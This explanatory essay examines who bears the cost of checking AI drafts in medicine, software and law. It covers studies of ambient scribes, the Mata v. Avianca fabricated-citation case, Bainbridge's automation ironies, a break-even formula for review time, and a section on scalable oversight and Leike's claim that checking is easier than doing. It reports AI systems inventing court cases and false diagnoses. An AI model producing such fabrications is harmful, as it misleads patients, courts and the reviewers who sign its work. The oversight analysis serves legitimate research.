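# Who checks AI output when checking needs an expert, and what it costs

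## How AI drafting moves work from writing to checking

Physicians, radiologists, programmers and lawyers spend much of their working time writing visit notes, X-ray reports, software changes and court briefs that other people act on. AI systems can now draft all of these in seconds or minutes. The drafts are fluent and mostly correct, but some contain errors that could injure a patient, break a program or lose a case, and those errors look much like the text around them. Finding them usually takes an *expert reviewer*, someone with the training or standing to judge the output, such as a physician, a senior engineer or a lawyer. Standing matters because even if a paralegal may spot a false citation, only a lawyer can answer to the court for the brief.

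In the common workflow, software writes a draft, a person checks it, and a person signs it (or, in software development, approves it). Often the same person checks and signs. The *verification burden* is the time, attention and liability that fall on whoever must find the errors in AI output. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI note-taking in healthcare, lists the tasks the guidance leaves to clinicians: learning how the product fails, explaining it to patients, comparing the draft with memory or a transcript, correcting negations and omissions, deciding whether an error matters medically, and filing the note under their professional name.

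### Four drafts and the people who check them

Before AI, a physician typed or dictated the visit note, sometimes with help from a human scribe, and signed it. The writer had been in the room, so a separate check seemed unnecessary. With an *ambient scribe*, software that records the visit and drafts the note, the physician checks a draft instead of writing one. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used such a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists errors including a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it, an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the physician had planned no such treatment, and the omission of a CT scan that the physician had discussed during the visit.

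Radiologists traditionally look at the image and dictate a report. In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes the draft and an attending (a fully qualified senior physician) corrects it. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested a model that put a draft into the reporting software within seconds of the X-ray. They compare the radiologist's new task to an attending editing a trainee's report. For eight X-rays, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax (a leak of air around the lung that can collapse it), but the radiologist described a small, suspected or uncertain one and alerted the treating team. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a trial at three Chinese hospitals where junior radiologists edited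 the AI's draft instead of writing their own, and a senior radiologist still revised and finalized the report.

Programmers separated writing code from checking it long before AI. An author submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to a codebase, and others review it before anyone merges it. Now the author can ask a coding agent such as GitHub's Copilot to write the change, and the agent then requests the author's review. If a repository requires approvals, that review does not count toward them under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so another person must approve the change. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let an approval by Copilot's review tool count toward the required number, though this setting is off by default.

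In a law firm, a junior lawyer has typically researched and drafted the brief, and a senior one has read and signed it. Opposing counsel and the judge's staff then look up the cases. The firm's own check failed in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury suit in the federal court in Manhattan. One lawyer used ChatGPT for research and wrote a brief that relied on court decisions that did not exist, and a colleague signed it without reading them. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

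### On whom the checking falls

The person who asked for the draft is the natural checker. With an AI scribe, that person is the physician, who is also the best informed because they heard the conversation. But the person responsible for checking a draft may not be able to do it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight asymmetry" for the position of a reviewer who must verify a draft without the knowledge, time or authority to do so. The idea was developed from discussions among health workers on Reddit, and the part about AI documentation is based on only four threads. That is enough evidence to describe the problem but far too little to estimate how common it is.

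When a requester leaves work undone, it passes to a colleague, usually a more senior one. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners with experience of code review. The respondents objected to AI-written pull requests that arrived without a reason for the change, evidence of testing beyond automated tests, or anyone to maintain the code after it was merged, but not to AI-written pull requests in general. A reviewer who takes on such a request has to supply the missing parts. Rahman and colleagues call this "reviewability debt", and even a correct change can carry a lot of it.

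Some people have to check drafts they never wanted, including the judge in *Mata*, the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and the scientists who referee papers. The effort needed to produce a draft used to protect them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of producing a plausible scientific paper once served as a rough filter on unreliable work. AI has weakened that filter without making verification easier to the same degree, and each new reader who wants to verify the paper must repeat the work. In software, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests from between July 2024 and July 2026 that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated contributions. Only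 13.9% of the submitters had disclosed their use of AI at the outset. The true number of such requests is probably higher, because the search could find only those that maintainers had marked.

Any error that everyone else misses finally reaches the patient or user. Nolan (2025) reported in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening. An AI-generated summary in his medical record listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, but he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with him.

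A staff member had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but became distracted and saved the original version. A representative of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) called this a one-off human error, while another NHS worker thought such slips fairly inevitable when the summaries are so inaccurate. The second view is more convincing, because a distraction while writing from scratch leaves a gap in the record, whereas a distraction while checking a draft leaves the software's version in place. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that where reviewers approve as a formality, third parties bear the consequences of undetected errors.

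### What a checker looks for

The UC Davis survey divided false statements into hallucinations, which nobody said during the visit, and accidental inclusions, which were part of the conversation but ended up in the wrong place. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Inclusions like this are easier to miss because the reader remembers hearing about the drug. Still, any false statement leaves a sentence on the page that someone can check against a source. Searching a legal database, for example, can expose an invented court decision.

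An omission leaves no incorrect sentence for the reader to catch. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested digital scribes, two of which left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin. A note without the allergy looks the same as an accurate note about a patient who has none. Reading the draft more slowly does not help much, because the reader must already have an idea of what belongs in it from another source, such as memory of the visit, the recording, the X-ray itself, the rest of the codebase or the case law. A physician who was at the visit can therefore catch an omission that a more experienced colleague who has only the note cannot.

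Omissions were also common, appearing in 18% of the UC Davis drafts, against 11.5% for hallucinations and 9.3% for accidental inclusions. Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes, graded the notes against lists of key facts that clinicians had prepared beforehand, and found that omissions made up about three quarters of all errors. The UC Davis physicians relied on their memory of the visit instead of a list, typically about four hours later, and omissions made up less than half of the errors they recorded (64 of 142). The two studies used different visits and counted errors differently, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is consistent with physicians overlooking some omissions in their own notes.

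A draft can also be correct in itself and answer the wrong question. Raskin and colleagues counted the reasons that software maintainers gave for rejecting pull requests or flagging them as AI slop. A program can detect the 42 requests that failed to build, but it takes someone who knows what the project is for to see that a change is pointless. Maintainers saw no value in 92 of the changes, for example because they tidied code that the project was already retiring. Another 46 dealt with faults that never occur in practice or added features that nobody had discussed, and 64 did not fix the underlying problem. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 requests, so these figures indicate rough proportions at best.

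### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, was the first clear statement that automation can leave people with a harder job. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

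An operator needs skill to take over from a machine, and skill fades without practice. After months of watching the machine, the operator has lost some of the skill needed in an emergency, which takes more skill than ordinary running. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

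Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help either, since people can copy down readings without taking them in.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are good. The operator cannot redo the calculations in time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the operator's judgement was inadequate for making the decision, it is hard to see what their acceptance is worth. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Bainbridge also mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the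 operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Anyone with an AI draft likewise has to consider whether checking it takes less effort than doing the work themselves.

The point about vigilance applies to documents mainly when readers are hurried or when drafts are so seldom wrong that most checking turns up nothing. A plant operator may have only seconds, while a lawyer can put the brief down and look up the cases, and Bainbridge thought that people free of time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The point about skill applies even when readers have time. A radiologist who has dictated thousands of reports checks an AI draft with a trained eye that a successor who has only ever edited drafts may lack.

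### Why this matters for overseeing AI

*Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge unaided. Most of its methods give the human judge help, often from another AI system, so that supervision can keep pace as the systems become more capable.

Medicine, software and law are relevant here because people in these fields already check AI output every day, with real consequences, and errors can often be confirmed later, as when the patient turns out not to have diabetes or a cited court decision is in no database. Checking is also easier in these fields than it is for work that no reviewer could have produced. The physician could have written the note and the lawyer could have found genuine cases, so these reviewers mostly lack time, attention or access to the source. If serious errors get past them anyway, a final check by a qualified person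 will not be enough for the harder work, unless scalable oversight gives that person enough additional help.

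## When checking a draft costs less than doing the work

Most plans to save expert time with AI drafts, and most methods of scalable oversight, assume that checking work is easier than doing it. That is true of only some tasks, and depends largely on how much the checker has to examine before accepting the result.

### Tasks that are cheap to check and tasks that are not

Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, even if the puzzle took an hour to solve. Checking a program that has a complete set of tests takes even less human effort, because a computer runs the tests. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean rejects a formal proof if any step does not follow, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted. All of these are *mechanical checks*, tests that a program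 can run without judgement.

Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. According to Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Wei also notes that preparation makes checking easier. An answer key makes marking a competition problem trivial, and a good set of tests does the same for code. But somebody has to prepare the key or the tests, and a new visit note or legal brief has neither.

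Much expert work takes a lot of effort to check. A physician cannot tell what a summary of a patient's record leaves out without rereading the record, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save. Checking a diagnosis means weighing the symptoms and the alternatives again, and the right answer may emerge only weeks later. To check a design decision, such as how to divide a large program into parts, a reviewer has to imagine the options the author rejected, and the problems caused by a bad choice may not appear until someone tries to change the program a year later.

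Checking a good draft can also take longer than checking a bad one, and most drafts are good. A lawyer can reject a brief after finding one invented court decision, but before accepting one, the lawyer has to look up every case and confirm that it supports the argument.

### The claim in alignment writing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training AI systems on human judgements of what the systems do, instead of on demonstrations of how to do it. They assumed that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. "Easier" could mean less labour or fewer insights, or could have a formal sense from computational complexity theory. They admitted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where producing an answer takes no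 effort, but thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation.

Jan Leike, the first author, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Leike used the claim in the essay *alignment mvp* to argue for automating alignment research. Leike finds it much easier to judge whether an idea is promising than to have a good one, and asks what the best of 100 or a million ideas from a future language model would look like. At a minute each, judging a million ideas would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so even a very quick check can become the main expense.

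Leike gave his fullest defence of the idea that checking work is easier than doing it in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, in December 2022. His examples include spectators who can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and buyers who can compare phones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, may take more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conference rejects most submissions, so two committees would often agree by chance, and they can agree on a paper without either having found its mistakes.

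Most of these examples also involve choosing between options, where an imperfect choice, such as buying the second-best phone or accepting a mediocre conference paper, does little harm. A physician who signs a note, however, has to catch even a single wrong dose in it.

Leike also gave counterexamples to the principle that checking work is easier than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. If reviewers suspect that code is malicious and don't dare run it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that what matters is whether the principle holds for the work people want to supervise, and that it does for academic research, including alignment research.

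By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall. But *Alignment is not solved* reported that a good part of a year's work on scalable oversight had brought little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success. Many current methods also depend on people being able to read and understand what the models produce. A reader replied that fuzzy judgements occur all through research, down to what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can separate them out for checking. The same is true of a visit note, because the software selects what to mention in every sentence.

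Critics have also questioned the mathematical support for the claim. Leike noted that most computer scientists believe some problems in a class called NP are much harder to solve than to check. But NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it cannot show that quick checks are common. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. A defender can reply that a customer should reject a baffling program and ask for one that obviously stops. This reply works well when many different answers would do, as with much software, but less well in medicine, because a patient's history can be complicated however clearly somebody writes it up.

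In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests that much of his wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, comes down to whether verifying solutions is generally "easy". That depends partly on how many errors a check is allowed to miss. Reviewing a paper is far quicker than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. Comparing checking with doing the work therefore requires an estimate of the harm done by the errors that get through.

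### The break-even formula

Suppose an expert can either do a task alone or prompt an AI system and check its draft. The expected cost per item, in minutes, is:

- with AI: p + v + e·d·r + e(1 − d)·L
- unaided: u + h·L

Here p is the time spent prompting and v is the *checking cost*, the expert time needed to check one item to the required depth. A share e of drafts contain a serious error. The reviewer finds a share d of these errors, the *detection rate*, and each error found takes r minutes to repair. The *residual error rate*, e(1 − d), is the share of items that still contain a serious error after checking. Each missed error takes L minutes of someone's time, whether the reviewer's or another person's. Working alone, the expert takes u minutes per item and makes a serious error in a share h of items.

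In this invented example, an expert needs 10 minutes to write a note (u) and half a minute to prompt an AI for a draft (p). One draft in ten has a serious error (e = 0.1), which takes 5 minutes to repair (r). The expert working alone errs in 2% of notes (h = 0.02). A careful check takes 3 minutes and finds 80% of the errors, while a skim takes 1 minute and finds 40%. The table gives the total time when a missed error wastes an hour and when it wastes 1,000 minutes, about two working days.

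| Way of working | Minutes spent on the note | Residual error rate | Total cost, L = 60 | Total cost, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft, careful check | 3.9 | 2% | 5.1 | 23.9 |
| AI draft, skim | 1.7 | 6% | 5.3 | 61.7 |
| No AI | 10 | 2% | 11.2 | 30 |

A carefully checked draft saves about six minutes over unaided work at any value of L, because both leave errors in 2% of notes. Skimming takes two minutes off the check, but when L is large, it is worse than working without the tool. A manager who measured only the time spent on each note would still rank skimming first.

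Skimming beats working alone only if a missed error takes less than about 207 minutes to fix. That figure is the 8.3 minutes saved per note divided by the extra 4% of notes that go out wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls it the "break-even defect cost" and calculates it for a published experiment with management consultants. On a task the experimenters picked because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who had the model and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60% got the right answer, against 84.5% of those without it. The model was worth using on that task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, which is not much longer than the task itself took.

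Skimming also beats the careful check whenever a missed error means less than 55 minutes of lost time. A clinic that loses only 50 of the 1,000 minutes, while patients and other clinics lose the rest, therefore saves time by skimming even though skimming wastes time overall. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this on a larger scale. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, but human time and slow feedback limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall, so companies gain by using unverified output while others carry the risk. They also note that the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Early experience with those products is a poor guide to v in a hospital or a law firm.

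OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, provides measured values for part of the formula. Experts reported needing 404 minutes on average to do a task, and graders needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts. But the speedup fell to 1.12 times once it included the time for an expert to review each attempt and redo the 61% that graders had not preferred to the human version. With the older GPT-4o, the whole process took longer than working without AI.

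GPT-5 is now an old model, and assuming that every losing attempt must be redone from scratch is harsh, since graders thought many were usable. But even if every attempt were acceptable, 109 minutes of review would limit the gain to less than fourfold, as Lijo points out. The calculation favors AI by treating review as perfect (d = 1) and leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures. It also leaves out the time people spend reviewing human work, which makes AI look worse by comparison.

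### How long a check should take

A reader who spends less time checking usually finds fewer errors. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error after v minutes is d = 1 − exp(−v/k), where k is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before. The reviewer should stop once another minute of checking is expected to save no more than a minute, which happens when the residual error rate has fallen to k/(L − r).

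The careful check and the skim in the invented example both fit this curve closely, with k at about 1.9 minutes. If a missed error wastes an hour, the best check takes about two minutes. If it wastes 1,000 minutes, the best check takes more than seven, so the "careful" three-minute check was much too short. The longer check reduces the total time lost from 23.9 minutes to about 10. That total is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer finds 98% of the errors, including omissions. Even so, the example shows that a sensible check of an important document can take nearly as long as writing it. Legal writers call a version of this problem the "verification-value paradox".

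The residual error rate at which the reviewer should stop does not depend on the model's error rate, e. A reviewer who knows that a better model makes fewer errors can stop sooner, but the share of items that still contain an error after checking stays the same until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Showing that a model has reached that point requires checking many drafts. In Lijo's example, where checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%, it would take 352 drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the model's error rate was below that.

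Reviewers seldom know e, and one who underestimates it will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking briefs that contained nine financial figures. When the true share of wrong drafts was 30% but the reviewer was told it was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when it was told the truth, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors survived only because it skipped checks. This result is for one model whose instructions spelled out the costs, and people may behave differently.

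An aid that speeds up checking can lower the detection rate even when the reader knows nothing about e. *HoT* (2025) describes a prompting method that makes a model highlight the facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. In a test with 63 students, those who saw the highlights took 47 seconds to judge an answer instead of 62. They correctly accepted 84% of the right answers, up from 79%, but recognized only 55% of the wrong ones, down from 72%. If nine answers in ten are right, the highlights raise the share of correct judgements by about three percentage points, even though more wrong answers get through. They do more harm than good where a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed error wastes a day. Experts might do better than these students, who had a two-minute limit, though radiologists have also missed more errors with a machine's help.

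### What makes checking slow

According to Ma, checking a scientific paper involves identifying the main claims, finding the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, confirming that the evidence supports the claims, judging whether the methods suit the question, and keeping track of limitations and contradictions. A reader can often form a first opinion of whether a paper is new or important from the abstract and a figure. Judging whether its claims are true takes much longer because it requires nearly all the tasks Ma lists.

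Reviewers spend much of this time reconstructing the reasoning behind a draft. Ma describes authors as having in mind something like a network that connects claims to evidence and assumptions. Writing turns the network into a sequence of sentences, and the reader has to rebuild it. An AI draft may have no such network behind it. A senior engineer puzzled by a colleague's code can ask the colleague to explain it, but someone who submits AI-written code may not know why it works as it does.

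If a draft lacks provenance, meaning a record of where each statement came from, the reader has to search for the sources as well as read the draft. If a visit note states that the patient stopped taking a drug in March, a link to that moment in the recording lets the physician confirm it in seconds. Without the link, the physician has to remember the conversation or listen to it again. The *HoT* experiment is a reason for caution, because a link can make a statement look verified just by being there, and it saves time safely only if the reader follows it.

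Long drafts take longer to read and contain more statements that could contradict each other. Ten statements form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Few readers compare every pair, even though a limitation on page 2 can undermine a conclusion on page 9. Longer drafts also used to take longer to write, which limited their length. With AI, producing a draft takes the user about the same time whether it runs to one page or ten, but the time needed to check it keeps growing.

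Errors are harder to find in fluent text. When people write about something they only half understand, their prose often becomes vague or awkward, and an experienced reader slows down there. An AI system can describe an invented court decision as smoothly as a real one, so the reader must read the whole draft equally closely. In Lijo's model, this means a larger k.

The formula counts v once, but many documents have several readers who need to rely on them, and as Ma observes, each reader spends that time again. In the invented example, four people who each spend three minutes checking the same note spend 12 minutes in total, more than the 10 it would have taken to write. If the first reviewer spent five extra minutes adding sources, and this saved the other three people two minutes each without making them less careful, the group would save one minute overall.

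## Clinical notes and patient messages: how much time is left after checking

A physician who uses an ambient scribe writes less and checks more. Because the same person does both, clinical notes are a good place to measure net time saved. Hospital record systems log how long each clinician spends on notes, and several research groups have used these logs to compare clinicians who have a scribe with those who do not.

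### About a minute per note

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual methods. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. In the Nabla group, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group's average also fell, by 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the benefit look almost twice as large as it was. Relative to the controls, Nabla users cut their time per note by 9.5%. DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

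The University of Wisconsin tested an ambient AI scribe with 66 clinicians over 24 weeks in a stepped-wedge trial, in which every participant eventually gets the tool, in random order. With the scribe, clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Work outside clinic hours also fell by half an hour a day. However, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that this reduction shrank to about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and was no longer statistically significant without the top 3% of observations. The reduction in note time held up in a similar test. Only clinicians willing to use the software could join, so they may have gained more from it than reluctant colleagues would.

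The largest comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was observational. It followed 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five American academic health systems and 6,772 colleagues who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, the adopters spent 16 fewer minutes (10%) on documentation and 13 fewer minutes (3%) in the record system overall. Their after-hours work did not change significantly, and they saw about half a patient more per week. At four of the five sites, the clinicians had chosen to adopt the scribe, and people who expect a tool to help them are more likely to choose it.

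All these averages include many notes that clinicians wrote without the scribe. Of the 1,809 adopters, 577 (32%) were known to use it for at least half their notes, though usage figures were missing for another 452. Those 577 saved an average of 27 minutes on documentation, compared with 16 for adopters overall. At UCLA, physicians turned Nabla on in 29.5% of visits. If the whole 23-second advantage over the control group came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds each time a physician used it.

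A comparison of individual visits gives nearly the same figure. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. When physicians used a scribe, they spent 73 fewer seconds on documentation during the shift and about 9 seconds more after it. They chose when to use it, and tended to use it with younger and less seriously ill patients. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the chosen visits may still have been simpler in ways that the records don't show.

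Saving a little over a minute per note adds up to more than 20 minutes over a day with 20 patients. But almost none of that time would be left if a proper check took a minute longer per note than physicians now spend.

The logs may also overstate the time saved. Stanford's software stopped counting after five seconds without activity, so it would count continuous typing but might miss time a physician spent reading without touching the mouse. Replacing typing with reading could therefore reduce the logged time even if the work took just as long. Some checking may also happen outside the note. Rotenstein and colleagues point out that documentation time fell by more than total time in the record system. They suggest that clinicians spent part of the difference on other tasks in the system, such as reviewing documentation for accuracy or answering messages, but they did not measure which.

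Clinicians who switch from a human scribe to an AI one may lose time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which physicians wrote more of the note themselves, and spent longer on it, with an AI scribe than with a human one. Afshar and Baumann report that at Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote scribes has fallen from 250 to 35 and the cost has fallen by $4.4 million. The health system saves that money even if its physicians now do some of the scribes' work.

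### Relief that the minutes don't explain

Clinicians usually think they save more time than the logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, the logs showed that heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. Heavy users should have saved the most, so the gap for all participants is probably wider. Colleagues' reports also vary a good deal. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one physician reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

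The effect on exhaustion is more impressive. In the Wisconsin trial, 56% of clinicians had high work exhaustion without the scribe and 35% had it with the scribe. At UCLA, exhaustion scores fell in both scribe groups. They fell at least as far among DAX users, who saved hardly any time, as among Nabla users, so time savings cannot be the whole explanation. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, also says the time savings are too modest to account fully for the drop in burnout that earlier studies found.

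In interviews after the trial, ten of the Wisconsin clinicians described a lower mental load and more attention to the patient. This makes sense, because a physician with a scribe does not have to type during the conversation or remember its details until evening. These are self-reports from people who knew they had the tool, and the medical-group pilot found no significant change in burnout, but two randomized trials point the same way as the interviews. A hospital that wants to keep its physicians could reasonably pay for a scribe even if it saved no time.

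Employers decide whether the freed time goes into better care. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a commentary, published alongside the five-system study, that warns health systems against justifying the cost of scribes by booking more visits. Extra visits would also give clinicians more drafts to check.

### What the drafts leave to catch

Most of the errors that physicians found in the UC Davis pilot were minor. The physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected, and 68% of the drafts had no error rated above 0. Taylor and colleagues found an error rated 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan, in 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%). At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would get about one potentially dangerous draft a day.

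People make mistakes in their own notes too, and the evidence on who does worse is mixed. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note, preferred the human notes in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). In a back pain case, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to an article in The Hospitalist. The gaps were especially wide when the recording had background noise or a speaker wore a mask.

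In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, by contrast, the AI notes scored higher. Across 18 pairs of notes on real outpatient appointments, they averaged 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' own notes. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. One likely reason for the disagreement is that clinicians in the veterans' study had a recording and a single task, whereas clinicians in a working clinic write between patients. The outpatient comparison is closer to the choice a hospital faces, but 18 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

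Some omissions will remain however good the software becomes. In the same Hospitalist article, Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told the medical publication Federal Practitioner that a scribe can document only what someone says aloud. If a physician feels a swollen gland and doesn't mention it, the finding will be missing from the draft, and only the physician can add it later.

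A scribe's behavior may also change after a physician has learned it. Afshar and Baumann note that the vendor controls the software and can update it without telling the hospital. They monitored their scribe for such drift during the trial and found none.

### How much physicians change

The company that supplied the UC Davis scribe also measured how much physicians edited 960 of the notes. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% to 69% across physicians.

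These figures reflect taste as well as how carefully people check. The ear, nose and throat specialists rated all 26 of their drafts as free of harmful errors, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about why they edit. Besides correcting errors, the clinicians adjusted wording to suit their specialty, reduce their legal risk and meet billing rules. A vital correction can also be small, since removing a false diagnosis of diabetes from a 500-word note may change only a handful of words.

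Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals watch for a rise in unedited notes as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. That could work for a single physician whose habits are known, but differences between physicians in how much they edit would mostly reflect how particular they are about style.

### Replies to patients

Patients also send their doctors written questions through hospital websites, and AI systems can draft the replies. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one physician caught all four. Even so, 90% of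 the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

A detection rate of one third is alarming for work that these physicians do every day. But the experiment was small, and in practice a physician may know the patient and remember something that contradicts the draft. The real rate could also be lower, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and readers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

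Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work AI-drafted replies to patient messages save. They trained models on nearly all of the 146,000 pairs of messages and replies they had collected from a rural US hospital system. To test a draft, they had another model compare it, sentence by sentence, with a clinician's reply to the same message and count what the clinician would have had to add or delete. On a test set of 100 partly synthetic messages, the best drafts reduced the editing by 25–26%.

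Even using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced it by only 24%, because clinicians answer the same message in different ways. A good draft can therefore score badly. Clinicians also asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%, which looks more like a real fault. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously wrong, so a hurried reader could have sent it.

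Dartmouth's announcement also includes a warning that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. The researchers did not time anyone, and the warning rests on the judgement of Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author. He thinks a clinician who has to change 75% of a message may be better off starting from scratch, and he guesses that drafts help substantially only when clinicians change less than 30%. If about three quarters of the editing remains even with the best models, many drafts are close to the point where they stop helping. Burdick also says that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

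*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in hospitals that tried AI-drafted replies to patients seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. The drafts did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

### Is some of the saved time skipped checking?

Physicians in the Biro experiment let most of the faulty drafts through, and physicians at UC Davis changed few words in their notes. Part of the minute saved per note may therefore be time that a proper check would have taken. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, would produce this pattern.

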